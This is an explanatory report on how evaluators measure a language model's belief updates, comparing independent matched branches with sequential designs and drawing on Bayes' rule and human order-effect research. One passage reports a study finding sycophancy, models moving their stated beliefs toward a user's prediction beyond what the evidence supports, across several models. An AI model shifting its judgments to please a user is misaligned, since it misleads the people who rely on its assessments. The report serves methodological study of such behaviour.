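# Measuring how a language model responds to new evidence: independent matched branches and sequential updating

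## What counts as a language model's belief and how an update is measured

A language model is a program that reads text and continues it one small piece, or token, at a time. If someone asks it how probable a claim is, it will usually give a number, and that number will often change if they add relevant evidence to the text and ask again. Researchers measure this change to learn whether a model weighs evidence well enough to forecast events or help with science, and whether it gives in to people who press it without offering evidence. The measurement is fairly simple with one piece of evidence, but with two, an evaluator has to decide how to present them, and that choice can change the result.

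Suppose a model reads the case file on a warehouse fire and gives a 50% probability that an electrical fault started it. The evaluator wants to know how the model responds to each of two more reports. Report A is from an electrician who found melted wiring, and report B is from a guard who saw the lights flicker shortly before the fire. In the separate-branch design, the evaluator makes two copies of the case file, adds A to one and B to the other, and asks for the probability in each copy. In the sequential design, the evaluator adds A to the file and asks for the probability, then adds B to the same file and asks again, recording the change at each step. The sequential design has three variants, which differ in what the model rereads.

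### What the model reads

The context is all the text a model reads before it answers: the developer's instructions, any documents, earlier questions and answers, and the current question. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, also counts the response as part of the context window and distinguishes the window from the much larger body of text used in training. The response is part of the window because each new token depends on the ones before it, so a model that reasons before answering adds to its own context.

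A model accessed through a programming interface normally retains nothing between calls. OpenAI describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation every time. A conversation with a model is therefore a growing document that the application resends in full at every turn. Anthropic's interface also accepts "synthetic" assistant messages, which the developer writes as if the model had given them.

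Both companies also offer features that store the conversation on their servers, so the developer doesn't have to resend it. The earlier turns still count as input, and OpenAI bills for them again at each step of a chain. An evaluator who wants a fresh context, one that holds nothing from earlier questions, has to leave these features off. Even a fresh context may contain instructions the evaluator didn't write. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) ran some models through command-line programming tools, which can put their own standing instructions before every question. Jhang could not control those instructions, so the conclusions for those models cover only "the model inside the harness".

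Developers can also change a model's answers by training it further, which alters its numerical weights. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), for example, is about carrying beliefs over from one saved version of a model to another. Separate branches and sequential designs both concern changes caused by text in the context, while the weights stay fixed.

### Three ways to read a belief

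Here, a model's belief is the probability or choice it gives when asked about a claim in a specified way. This usage comes from behavioural economics. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) adopt it in *BASIL*, a framework for measuring sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), without assuming that the number corresponds to any internal state. An update is the change in that probability or choice, from the baseline or from the previous step, after the model receives evidence.

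Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a number defined this way predicts what else the model does. They asked each of several models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the outcomes of social science experiments. The models had to state a probability for a few of the questions and make a decision for most, such as whether to take a bet at given odds. The researchers then fitted one hidden number per case and tested how well it predicted answers they had held back. For highly capable models, it ranked the held-back answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A single stated probability had over 90% of that predictive value in the best models, but much less in weak ones. Asking a strong model for a probability is therefore a reasonable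 way to measure its current belief.

The most common way to measure a model's belief is to ask it for a number, which works with any model that can follow the instruction. The main defect of this method is that answers cluster at the ends of the scale. When Jhang asked three models directly, between 25 and 42% of the answers were at most 5% or at least 95%, and a model that starts at 100% has no room to move up. Asking for five weighted estimates and averaging them cut that share to between 4 and 14%, but it also shrank the updates. With the same evidence, the average movement in the expected direction fell from 18.6 points to 10.7 in the small open model Qwen3-8B, and from 20.0 to 6.3 in OLMo-2-7B. The definition has to include "in a stated way" because the size of the measured update depends on how the model is asked.

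A second method measures belief from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. Before a model emits a token, it computes a probability for every token it could emit, so an evaluator can pose a question with a short fixed answer and read off that answer's probability. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* with sentences such as "My favourite author is", comparing the probability of one name against another before and after a remark about reading tastes. This method needs no repeated sampling, but the permitted answers must hold a large enough share of the total probability. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a share of at least 0.3 and do not interpret results below it. Providers also often withhold token probabilities. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on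 OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message to the effect that reasoning models do not support them. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) accordingly use token probabilities for models that answer at once and stated probabilities for models that reason first.

The last reading is the share of answers that affirm the claim when the model is asked the same question many times, each time in a fresh context. It requires the most queries. Atwell and colleagues also tried a shortcut, asking the model how many times out of ten it would call the claim true, but this amounts to asking for a stated probability.

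A model's stated confidence, token probabilities and sampled answers can give very different measures of its belief. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) finds stated confidence 25 to 60 points higher than token probability on the same set of hard ten-choice questions, in models that answered fewer than a third of them correctly. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* compares token probabilities with sampled answers and finds sharper differences in belief with sampling. There is no agreement on which measure is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites studies that favour each of the three and shows that their ranking can reverse depending on the method of comparison.

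Li and colleagues found that the same evidence may affect one measure of a model's belief and barely affect another. They gave models information about a biased coin, either as a written-out record of 64 tosses or as a sentence stating the coin's rate of heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, the token probability that the next toss would be heads tracked the record fairly closely (a slope of 0.74, where 1 is perfect tracking) but barely responded to the sentence (0.01). When asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, the smaller models followed the sentence and largely missed the record. Whether an evaluator concludes that a model ignored the evidence can therefore depend on which measure they use.

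Whichever reading of belief is used, a model's answers vary from run to run unless the evaluator turns off the randomness in how it picks tokens. Jhang gave three models the same prompts twice, and the answers differed by an average of 9.6, 7.7 and 2.3 points. Part of this variation comes from the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several independent pieces of reasoning about a case, then sampled several probabilities after each piece. About half of the variation came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. An update is therefore best measured as the difference between two averages, each with its own sampling error.

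### How far evidence should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the standard for how much a belief ought to move. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. For a claim $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If electricians find melted wiring like this three times as often after electrical fires as after other fires, report A has a likelihood ratio of 3. A belief of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and multiplying by 3 gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. Suppose report B also has a ratio of 3, so that B alone would also take the model from 50% to 75%.

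Suppose the case file had been more damning and the model had started at 90%. The odds are 9 to 1, report A raises them to 27 to 1, and the belief rises to 96.4%. The same report moves one belief by 25 percentage points and the other by 6.4, and both updates are correct. Evidence of different strengths can also produce moves of the same size. Going from 50% to 60% takes a likelihood ratio of 1.5, while going from 89% to 99% takes one of about 12.

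Taking logarithms removes the distortion. The log-odds of a belief $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and on this scale Bayes' rule is addition, so the new log-odds equal the old log-odds plus the log of the likelihood ratio. With natural logarithms, report A adds 1.10 in both cases, from 0 to 1.10 and from 2.20 to 3.30. The scale causes problems near 0% and 100%, where stated probabilities often fall. The step from 99% to 99.9% counts for about twice as much as report A, and 100% has no finite log-odds, so an analyst has to cap extreme answers.

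The likelihood ratio of a report depends on what evidence the reader already has. Li and colleagues point out that one head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both make the next toss 50% likely to be heads, assuming that every bias of the coin was equally probable at the start. One more head raises the first prediction to 60% and the second to 51.2%, so the new toss has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 against the short record and about 1.05 against the long one. Two branches that both start at 50% are therefore comparable only if they start from the same text.

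Even the form of that text affects how actual models update. A list of 64 tosses and a one-line count of the same tosses are identical evidence. Li and colleagues matched the two so that the model's current estimate was the same for both, then added the same sixteen new tosses to each. In five of the six models they ran on their own machines, one estimate moved 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other. The difference nearly vanished when a model first wrote out the counts in its reasoning.

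### Direction, amount and relevance

The least demanding test of an update is whether it goes in the right direction. Jhang took short everyday scenes, each with a hypothesis about it, and added a sentence that human annotators had marked as either strengthening or weakening the hypothesis. Jhang asked for each probability in a separate, fresh context. Qwen3-8B moved in the marked direction 66% of the time, OLMo-2-7B 55%, and OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol 83%. The models moved in the opposite direction 9 to 16% of the time, and in the remaining cases the probability did not change. The annotations give only a direction, so they cannot show whether the moves were too large or too small, and Jhang makes no claim about this.

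Judging whether a model has updated by the right amount requires a likelihood ratio. In coin problems, the ratio follows from the set-up. For claims about the world, researchers often take it from the model itself. Atwell and colleagues ask the model separately for the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false. If a model answers 60% and 20% for the melted wiring, its answers imply a ratio of 3, so from a baseline of 50% it should reach 75%. If it gives 90%, it has over-updated relative to its own figures. This tests only consistency, so a model that badly misjudges how strongly melted wiring supports the claim could still pass.

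Imran and colleagues ran a test of this kind on log-odds and found that models often update in the right direction but by the wrong amount. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model moved in the direction its own likelihoods implied about 75% of the time, but its updates grew with a slope of only 0.46 against the implied ones, where a perfect reasoner would have a slope of 1. Every other model they tested also updated too little. These were all fairly small models without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so the result should not be applied to current systems. Imran and colleagues also doubt that token probability is a good stand-in for the beliefs that guide action. Filbry and colleagues tested newer models and found that those answering without reasoning violated Bayes' rule, while modern reasoning models computed the exact posterior when a formula for it existed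 and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of data.

A model can also change its belief without good reason. This is hard to judge when the change follows a user's opinion, because the opinion may itself be evidence. Atwell and colleagues compare three versions of a question: one with the evidence alone, one that adds an unnamed third party's prediction of the outcome, and one in which the user makes the same prediction. They count any shift beyond the one the third party produces as sycophancy, and they found it across several models. This method assumes that the user knows no more about the matter than a stranger would, which seems reasonable for moral judgments but not when the user witnessed the event in question.

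Text with no bearing on the claim is easier to handle because the correct update is zero. Li and colleagues used such text as a placebo. They shifted certain models' answers about the coin by writing directly into the models' internal activations, then tested whether new tosses would undo the shift. Sixteen tosses undid it in two 8-billion-parameter models. An equally long description of a town library left the shifted answer unchanged, so the reversal was due to the tosses and not just to added text.

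## Four ways to present several pieces of evidence

An evaluator can present two reports on the warehouse fire to a model in four ways. These designs are easiest to tell apart by what the model reads when the evaluator has finished with report A and asks for a probability given report B.

With separate branches, the model reads reports A and B in different copies of the case file and answers the same question in each, so neither report can affect the answer to the other. The evaluator compares each answer with the model's answer on the case file alone. An experimenter can't do this with a person, who would still remember the melted wiring from report A when reading the guard's account in report B.

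In a cumulative context, the model reads the case file, report A, report B and the question. The evaluator also asks for a probability after report A, but does so in a separate context, so the model doesn't see that question or its answer here. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, asking about the same biological hypothesis with every number of experimental results from 0 to 16.

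In a running conversation, the model reads the case file, report A, the question, its own answer of 75%, report B, and the question again. Chatbot conversations follow this design by default. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compares this design, which it calls "multi-turn" delivery, with the cumulative context, which it calls "single-turn" delivery.

With a carried-forward estimate, the model reads the case file, a line giving its previous estimate as 75%, report B and the question. It no longer sees report A, only the estimate it gave after reading that report. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) uses a fuller version, in which the model receives its last risk estimate for a hospital patient together with its reasons. The paper compares this with an "independent" condition, which omits the estimate but still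 includes the patient's earlier measurements, so it is closer to what this report calls a cumulative context than to a separate branch.

The table shows what the model can see besides the case file, report B and the current question.

| In view when the model answers about report B | Separate branches | Cumulative context | Running conversation | Carried-forward estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier evidence (report A) | No | Yes | Yes | Only if the evaluator adds it or a summary of it |
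| Earlier questions | No | No | Yes | No |
| Earlier answers | No | No | Yes, all of them | The latest one |
| Earlier reasoning | No | No | If the application keeps it | Only if the evaluator passes it on |

The carried-forward estimate is the least strictly defined of the four designs, because the evaluator has to decide what to pass on with the number. The forecasting agent in Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) searches the web for up to ten steps before it answers a question about a future event. At each step it writes down a probability, along with its level of confidence, the main evidence on each side and any open questions. One version of the agent rereads all its earlier notes, searches and results at every step, while the other rereads only the starting text, its latest notes and the latest result.

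Murphy ran both versions twice on each of 100 questions and compared them on the 92 for which every run finished. The full history scored 72.7 and the short memory 75.1, on a scale where a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always answers 50% gets 50. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 4.4 points, so the two may well be equally good. The agent also chooses its own searches, so the two versions may not have read the same evidence. The comparison is useful to someone building a forecasting agent, but it can't show how either kind of memory changes the response to a given report.

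A number alone doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In their coin experiments, Li and colleagues measured how many new tosses an existing belief was worth. For a perfect reasoner, a belief based on 64 tosses is worth 64. Across nine models, it was worth 20 to 53 when the model could reread the tosses written out one by one, and 9 to 151 when it read only the counts. Models with 397 billion parameters came no closer to 64 than models with 8 billion. They also gave models only a rate of heads from a source, which resembles a carried-forward estimate. Under one wording of the question, no amount of new evidence changed the answer. Under another wording with the same correct answer, the rate was worth 54 tosses.

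Their explanation is that these models retain an answer without the evidence behind it, and infer how firmly to hold it from whatever text they reread. A line reading "your previous estimate was 75%" gives them very little information for this, but written reasoning can supply more. When a model first wrote out the counts, 64 tosses were worth 58 to 67 in either form, although the answer followed the written count even when that count was wrong. Including the model's reasons with its estimate may therefore produce quite different updates from including the estimate alone, so evaluators should report which they did.

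### Independent and matched

Branches are independent if nothing produced in one, including the model's answers, reasoning and summaries, enters another. Branches are matched if they are identical except for the evidence under comparison. Branches can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other.

An evaluator might open a fresh context for each report but ask "How likely is it that an electrical fault started the fire?" in one and "Could the fire have been electrical? Give a probability" in the other. The branches are independent, since neither contains anything from the other, but the different wording means they are not matched. If report A produces a bigger update than report B, the evaluator can't tell whether the report or the phrasing caused the difference.

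For the opposite case, suppose the evaluator does a trial run with report A, likes the model's summary of the case, and pastes it into the case file as background. The evaluator then copies the new file, adding A to one copy and B to the other. The copies differ only in the report, so they are matched. But the model wrote the summary after reading about the melted wiring, and that summary now comes before the guard's report. Even if the summary never mentions the wiring, it may describe the building in a way that favours an electrical cause. Any such slant enters both branches, and running each branch more times will not average it out.

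Small differences in presentation can spoil a match. Jhang gave models the same sentence of evidence with two introductions, "Here is something else you learned" and "Someone said that". Across the 15 set-ups in the formal tests, the models moved 16 to 29 points in the expected direction, averaged over strengthening and weakening sentences. In 13 of these set-ups, they reliably moved less when the sentence was introduced as hearsay, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. If an evaluator introduced the electrician's report as fact and the guard's as something "someone said", the guard's report would probably move the model less for that reason alone.

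Hearsay is also weaker evidence, so a smaller update may be the correct response to it. Before judging whether the branches match, the evaluator has to decide whether the introduction is part of the evidence or part of the frame, which depends on what they want to know. If they want to know how models treat hearsay, the two introductions are the evidence, and everything after them has to stay the same. For a question about wiring and flickering lights, both branches need the same introduction.

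The same two requirements distinguish the sequential designs. In a cumulative context, neighbouring steps satisfy both, because the text with report A and the text with reports A and B differ only in B, and neither includes the model's answers. Unlike in the branch design, the baseline for B's update already contains A. In a running conversation, the text gains report B between one answer and the next, but it also gains a question and the model's own reply, so we can't safely attribute the change in probability to B. With a carried-forward estimate, the text gains report B and the earlier estimate but loses report A.

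### A matched pair and an unmatched one

Imran and colleagues, who found that small models updated too little, built their test from contexts that satisfy both requirements. Each context opens with the same short history, such as a remark that the speakers have been discussing literary styles. The baseline context then continues with "My favourite author is", while the updated context adds "I prefer reading social observers" before that phrase. A third kind of context names the favourite author first, and the researchers measure the probability that the remark about social observers follows. These probabilities are the likelihoods used in Bayes' rule.

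The researchers computed each of these quantities in a separate instance of the model. Since the model only assigns probabilities to text the researchers supply, it generates no answer that could leak from one context to another. The contexts for the baseline and the updated belief differ by exactly one sentence. The context for the likelihood contains a different question, but the researchers use the result to work out what the update should have been and don't subtract it from the other two as if it were another branch.

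Their main measure, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, is the correlation between the updates the model should have made by its own likelihoods and the updates it did make. For two candidate answers $c_1$ and $c_2$ and a piece of evidence $x$,

$$\text{BCC}=\text{Corr}\left(\log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)},\;\;\log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)}-\log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}\right),$$

where every probability also depends on the shared history. Imran and colleagues took the correlation over 6,460 combinations of answers, evidence and history in ten categories. It was 0.48 for a version of GPT-2 with 140 million parameters and 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion. Across all the models they tested, the coefficient rose closely with the logarithm of the number of parameters (a correlation of 0.906).

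A high coefficient does not mean that the updates are the right size. Multiplying every update by the same positive constant doesn't change the correlation, so a model that always moved half as far as it should would still score 1. Imran and colleagues had considered measuring the average error instead, but a model that gave every token the same probability would get a perfect score, because its expected and actual updates would both be zero.

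Matching also leaves some things uncontrolled, such as the length of the evidence. In the category on novelists, the inserted evidence ranges from two words ("subtle irony") to 37, so the updated context differs from the baseline in length as well as content. Imran and colleagues found that updates fell further short when the evidence text was less probable. Longer texts are less probable as a whole, so length may explain some of the shortfall, but their design can't separate the effect of length from that of content.

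*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) uses a pair of prompts that is harder to classify. Its test, EvolveCast, pairs yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus with news articles. To choose an article, the researchers start with a user's comment on the question, search for articles from the week before the comment, and keep the one most similar to it. This yields 1,613 question-article pairs. One prompt contains only the question, and the other adds the article. The researchers compare the change in the model's answer with the change in the average forecast of Metaculus users.

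The two prompts also give different dates as today's date. The prompt without news uses the date of the question, and the prompt with news uses the date of the article. Both state that the model has no access to later information. The task wording differs slightly too, because in the prompt with news the request for an estimate includes the phrase "given the recent news update".

By the definition above, this pair is not matched, and the date is more than a technicality. The paper's own example of a question is whether GPT-6 will be released in 2026. Imagine a model that gives 60% in January. By October, with no release, it might give 40% without reading any news, and an encouraging headline might then bring it up to 50%. EvolveCast would record a fall of 10 points, although the headline caused a rise of 10. Writing $T_0$ and $T_1$ for the two dates, the measured change has two parts:

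$$p(T_1,\text{news})-p(T_0)=\big[p(T_1,\text{news})-p(T_1)\big]+\big[p(T_1)-p(T_0)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the news, and the second is the effect of the date. A third prompt, with the later date and no news, would separate the two effects.

Yuan and colleagues changed the date deliberately, for two reasons. The first is realism, since a human forecaster forms a view on one day and revises it later when news arrives. This suits their comparison with the average human forecast, which also moves between the two dates and reflects the passing of time as well as the news. The second is that comparing a model with itself largely cancels whatever it already knew about the question from training. This is true, but a single date would work equally well, because the cancelling comes from using the same model and the same question twice. The pair is therefore suitable for testing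 whether a model's forecast moves over time as the average human forecast does, but not for measuring how far one article moves a model.

The 2026 version of the paper reports results for six models of up to 8 billion parameters, three of them trained to reason before answering. It sorts each change into up, down or no real change, and checks whether the model's label matches the crowd's. Random guessing would match a third of the time. With stated probabilities, agreement ranged from 22 to 35%, and only two models did better than guessing, both slightly. All six were further from the crowd's forecast after the news than before it. Results based on token probabilities were about as poor.

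Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models respond too weakly to news. Jhang objects that the main text never directly compares the size of the models' changes with the crowd's. The squared error it reports is the same whether an update is 10 points too big or 10 points too small. The answer format is also a problem, because the models gave their confidence as a whole number from 1 to 10. The smallest change they could express was therefore about 10 percentage points, while the paper's own example of a sensible human update is a 5-point change, from 60% to 65%.

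The same models did better when the researchers showed them the news and asked directly whether the forecast should rise, fall or stay the same. Agreement for the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model rose from 34% to nearly 49%. The articles evidently contained usable information, and at least part of the failure came from turning it into two probabilities and subtracting one from the other.

In a further test, Yuan and colleagues replaced the latest article with every article between the two dates, in chronological order. This turns the prompt with news into a cumulative context and brings the model's information closer to that of the crowd, who could follow events throughout. Agreement fell from 35% to 32% in the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and from 34% to 30% in the 8-billion-parameter one, and hardly changed in the smallest model. All of these models are far weaker than current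 leading systems, so the figures are a poor guide to how those systems would respond.

### Long histories and overlapping evidence

Branches can also start from a long conversation. For example, an investigator may have discussed the fire with a model for an hour, and the model may have already said that it suspects the wiring. The evaluator can save that conversation word for word, then add report A to one copy and report B to another. The branches are still independent and matched. The model's earlier remarks are part of the baseline because they came before the split. Zeng and Zhang do something similar when they hold the model's earlier assessment of a patient fixed and vary only the new breathing measurements.

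The results then apply to that history. A model that has spent an hour defending the electrical theory may respond differently to both reports than a model that has just received the case file, and the difference between the effects of A and B may change too. Each branch also needs an exact copy of the history. If the evaluator replays the investigator's questions in each branch and lets the model answer them again, the answers will vary and the branches will no longer share a baseline. If the investigator has already mentioned the melted wiring, report A adds little in its own branch, while report B in effect follows A, as it would in a cumulative context.

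It also matters where the branches divide. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that writes out long reasoning before each move in a simple maze. They cut the recorded reasoning at 98,310 points, spread over 1,276 moves, and at each point forced the model to choose a direction immediately. Each forced choice is a separate branch and is never added back to the reasoning. The model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When they moved unfinished reasoning from one decision into another, the forced choice tended to follow the transplanted text. An evaluator who adds evidence near the end of such reasoning will usually be testing a model that has already settled on a move, and the same evidence may have a different effect near the beginning.

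Another problem arises when the evidence in one branch mentions the evidence in another. The guard's report might read, "After the electrician showed me the melted wiring, I remembered that the lights had flickered." Both requirements still hold, because nothing the model produced in one branch enters the other and the two files differ only in the report. But the guard's branch now contains the electrician's finding. This is contamination, which occurs when evidence, questions or answers from one condition affect another. If the two findings each have a likelihood ratio of 3, and neither makes the other more or less likely once the cause of the fire is known, a model that accepts both will go from 50% to 90%. The evaluator will then assign the guard's observation a ratio of 9 instead of 3.

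The simplest remedy is to cut the mention, if the report still makes sense without it. Otherwise, the evaluator should treat the branch as a test of both findings together, and add a branch with only the flickering lights if they want to measure that finding alone. News is especially prone to this problem. Jhang notes that a single item in EvolveCast may combine several events. Labels can also hint at other evidence. A model that finds a document headed "Report B" in an otherwise complete file could infer that a report A exists, and may take its absence into account, so it's safer to give the added document the same plain heading in every branch.

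## Why a model can be reset between conditions and a person cannot

The statement that the electrician's finding in report A moved a belief by 25 points is a causal claim. It compares what a person believes after reading the report with what the same person would have believed at that moment without reading it. Holland (1986) explained in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that nobody can check such a claim directly, because only one of the two beliefs can be observed.

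Take a juror $u$ who has the case file on the warehouse fire. Let $Y_A(u)$ be the probability of an electrical fault that the juror gives after reading the file and report A, and $Y_0(u)$ the probability after reading the file alone. The effect of report A on this juror is

$$Y_A(u)-Y_0(u).$$

The juror has either read the report or not, so an experimenter can observe only one of the two values. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. He also stresses that an effect is always relative to some alternative. Report A might raise a juror's answer by 25 points compared with no report but not at all compared with report B, so a statement of A's effect needs to name the alternative.

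The obvious way around the problem is to question the juror both before and after they read the report. According to Holland, this needs two assumptions. Temporal stability means that the juror would give the same answer to the file alone whenever the experimenter asked. Causal transience means that reading the file and answering once doesn't change what the juror says later. Both assumptions are reasonable for a light switch, but a juror may keep thinking about the fire between the two questions, or may want to stay close to the first figure they gave. If the experimenter also wants to test report B on the same juror, causal transience fails because the juror can't be made to forget report A.

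People carry beliefs over even when the task changes. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The assistant had a different fixed accuracy in each task. For every 10 points higher a person estimated the assistant's accuracy at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Some carryover seems sensible to me, since the assistant was the same throughout, but it means that the three starting beliefs were not independent measurements.

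### Different people or the same people

In a between-subject design, different people read different reports. Holland describes this as giving up on the effect for one juror and estimating the average effect over a population. How people end up in each group matters a great deal. If the report has the same effect $T$ on everyone, the difference between the group that read A and the group that read only the file is

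$$T+\big[E(Y_0\mid\text{read A})-E(Y_0\mid\text{read only the file})\big],$$

where $E$ stands for an average. The bracket is the gap that would have existed between the groups anyway. If the people who read A happened to be electricians, who would have said 60% from the file alone when the others said 50%, the report would get credit for an extra 10 points. Random assignment makes the bracket zero on average, but chance still leaves some gap in any one experiment.

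Shrinking that gap can take many more jurors. Suppose jurors' answers have a standard deviation of 20 points and 100 jurors read each report. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of 2.8 points, and the experiment would miss a true difference of 5 points more often than not. The average effect may also not match the effect on any individual juror. If a report moves half the jurors by 50 points and the rest not at all, the average effect is 25 points.

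In a within-subject design, every juror reads both reports, so each juror's general tendency to give high or low answers cancels out. If answers to the two reports correlate at 0.8 across jurors, a total of 100 jurors reduces the standard error to 1.3 points. The drawback is carryover, meaning any effect of the first report or the first question on the second answer.

One of the two standard ways to deal with carryover in an experiment is a washout period, a pause long enough for the first treatment to wear off. This works well for a drug because a pharmacologist can measure when it has left the blood. But nobody knows how long evidence of melted wiring will keep affecting a juror's judgment, and the only way to find out is to ask the juror, which adds another question to the sequence. A long pause also lets the juror forget parts of the case file, so the second report no longer starts from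 the same baseline.

The other is counterbalancing, in which half the jurors read A first and half read B first. Suppose each report moves a fresh juror by 25 points, but B moves a juror who has already read A by only 12, and A moves a juror who has already read B by 20. Averaging over both orders gives 22.5 points for A and 18.5 for B, so two equally strong reports appear to differ by 4 points, and both look weaker than they are. Counterbalancing removes carryover from the comparison only when the carryover is equally large in both directions. The experimenter could discard everything after the first report, but that turns the study back into a between-subject design. The number of orders also grows quickly with the number of reports, reaching 120 for five.

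Counterbalancing at least shows whether order matters. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) had people judge whether a hidden set of sticks was longer or shorter than five inches on average. Two contestants each showed the judge one stick. One stood to gain if the judge said "longer", and the other if the judge said "shorter". The "longer" contestant always went first in the first version, but the researchers randomised the order in the replication. When the two sticks were equally strong evidence for opposite sides, judges gave more weight to the one they saw second. The fixed order alone could not have distinguished this effect from a general leaning towards "shorter".

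### How an intermediate question can change the final answer

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model of such order effects in 1992. In their belief-adjustment model, a person who gives a judgment after each item starts from the current belief and adjusts it. In the notation that Barnett and colleagues use, with $p$ for the belief,

$$p_k=p_{k-1}+w_k\,\big(s(e_k)-R\big).$$

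Here $p_k$ is the belief after item $k$, $s(e_k)$ is the strength of that item, $R$ is the reference point for judging strength, and $w_k$ is a weight between 0 and 1. When evaluating a single claim, $R$ is zero and strength runs from −1 to 1. The weight is $1-p_{k-1}$ for evidence in favour and $p_{k-1}$ for evidence against. The original model also has constants for a person's sensitivity to each kind of evidence, which are set to 1 here. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT*, describe the result as a contrast effect, in which bad news lowers a belief more, and good news raises it less, the higher the belief already is.

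Suppose a juror starts at 50% and reads report A, with a strength of 0.5, and then a firefighter's report of a strong smell of petrol, with a strength of −0.5. Report A closes half the distance to certainty, raising the juror's belief to 75%. The petrol report then halves that belief to 37.5%. In the opposite order, the belief falls to 25% and then rises to 62.5%. The later item has more influence in both orders, which psychologists call recency. For supporting evidence of strength $a$ and opposing evidence of strength $b$, the gap between the two final beliefs is exactly $ab$, whatever the starting belief. Two items on the same side produce no gap, because each multiplies the remaining doubt (or the remaining belief) by a fixed factor, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

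If the juror gives only one judgment, at the end, the model has a different formula:

$$p_k=p_0+w_k\,\big(s(e_1,\dots,e_k)-R\big).$$

The juror now combines all the items into one overall strength and adjusts the initial belief once. If the two reports count equally, they cancel, and the juror stays at 50%. If the first report has 60% of the weight, the overall strength is 0.1 when A comes first, and the final belief is 55%. When the petrol report comes first, the final belief is 45%. The earlier item now has more influence, which is called primacy. If a juror reads A and then the petrol report, being asked twice instead of once therefore lowers the final belief from 55% to 37.5%.

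Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions for mixed evidence also depend on the length and difficulty of the material:

| Mixed evidence | Judgment after each item | One judgment at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short and complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long series | Primacy | Primacy |

Complex material produces recency even with a single question, because people who can't hold it all in mind update as they read. In a long series, later items have less and less effect as people tire or become set in their view. When the task is to estimate a quantity, the model uses the current belief as the reference point, so each judgment is a moving average of the last judgment and the new item. With a constant weight, this produces recency even when all the evidence points the same way.

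*A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012) describes a medical experiment by Bergus and colleagues that fits the step-by-step formula quite well. The researchers told 315 physicians about a woman's complaint and asked how likely she was to have an infection. The average estimate was 67%. Among physicians who then read her history and examination findings, it rose to 78%, then fell to 51% after they read the laboratory results. Among those who read the laboratory results first, it fell to 44%, then rose to 59% after they read the history and examination findings. The laboratory results removed about 35% of the current estimate in one order and 34% in the other, as the formula requires. The history and examination findings fit less well, closing 33% of the gap between the current estimate and 100% when they came first and 27% when they came second.

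Experiments that vary when people answer are more useful for measuring the effect of the extra question. In *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, Tubbs, Messier and Knechel (1990) ran four such experiments with a total of 251 experienced auditors. Order made no significant difference when all the evidence pointed the same way. In one of the two experiments with mixed evidence, order mattered only when auditors gave a judgment after each item. In the other, it mattered whether they gave judgments after each item or only at the end. An experimenter therefore can't assume that asking once at the end will prevent recency. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found, in both between-subject and within-subject experiments, that training doesn't reliably prevent it either.

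Later reviews give the model mixed support. Pietsch and Messier (2017), in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting*, conclude that accounting studies generally find the recency effects the model predicts, but that factors outside the model can weaken or remove them. A meta-analysis, *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, concludes that its results undermine key assumptions of the model. The model is therefore a doubtful guide to the direction of order effects in a new setting. The case for treating an intermediate question as part of the experiment is stronger, because it depends only on the finding that the timing of judgments can matter.

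### What a fresh context changes

With a language model, the subject $u$ is a particular version of the model together with a particular baseline text. The evaluator can observe both $Y_A(u)$ and $Y_0(u)$ by running separate branches. The branches use the same weights, so there are no differences between people to average out. They are also independent, so there is no carryover to wash out or counterbalance.

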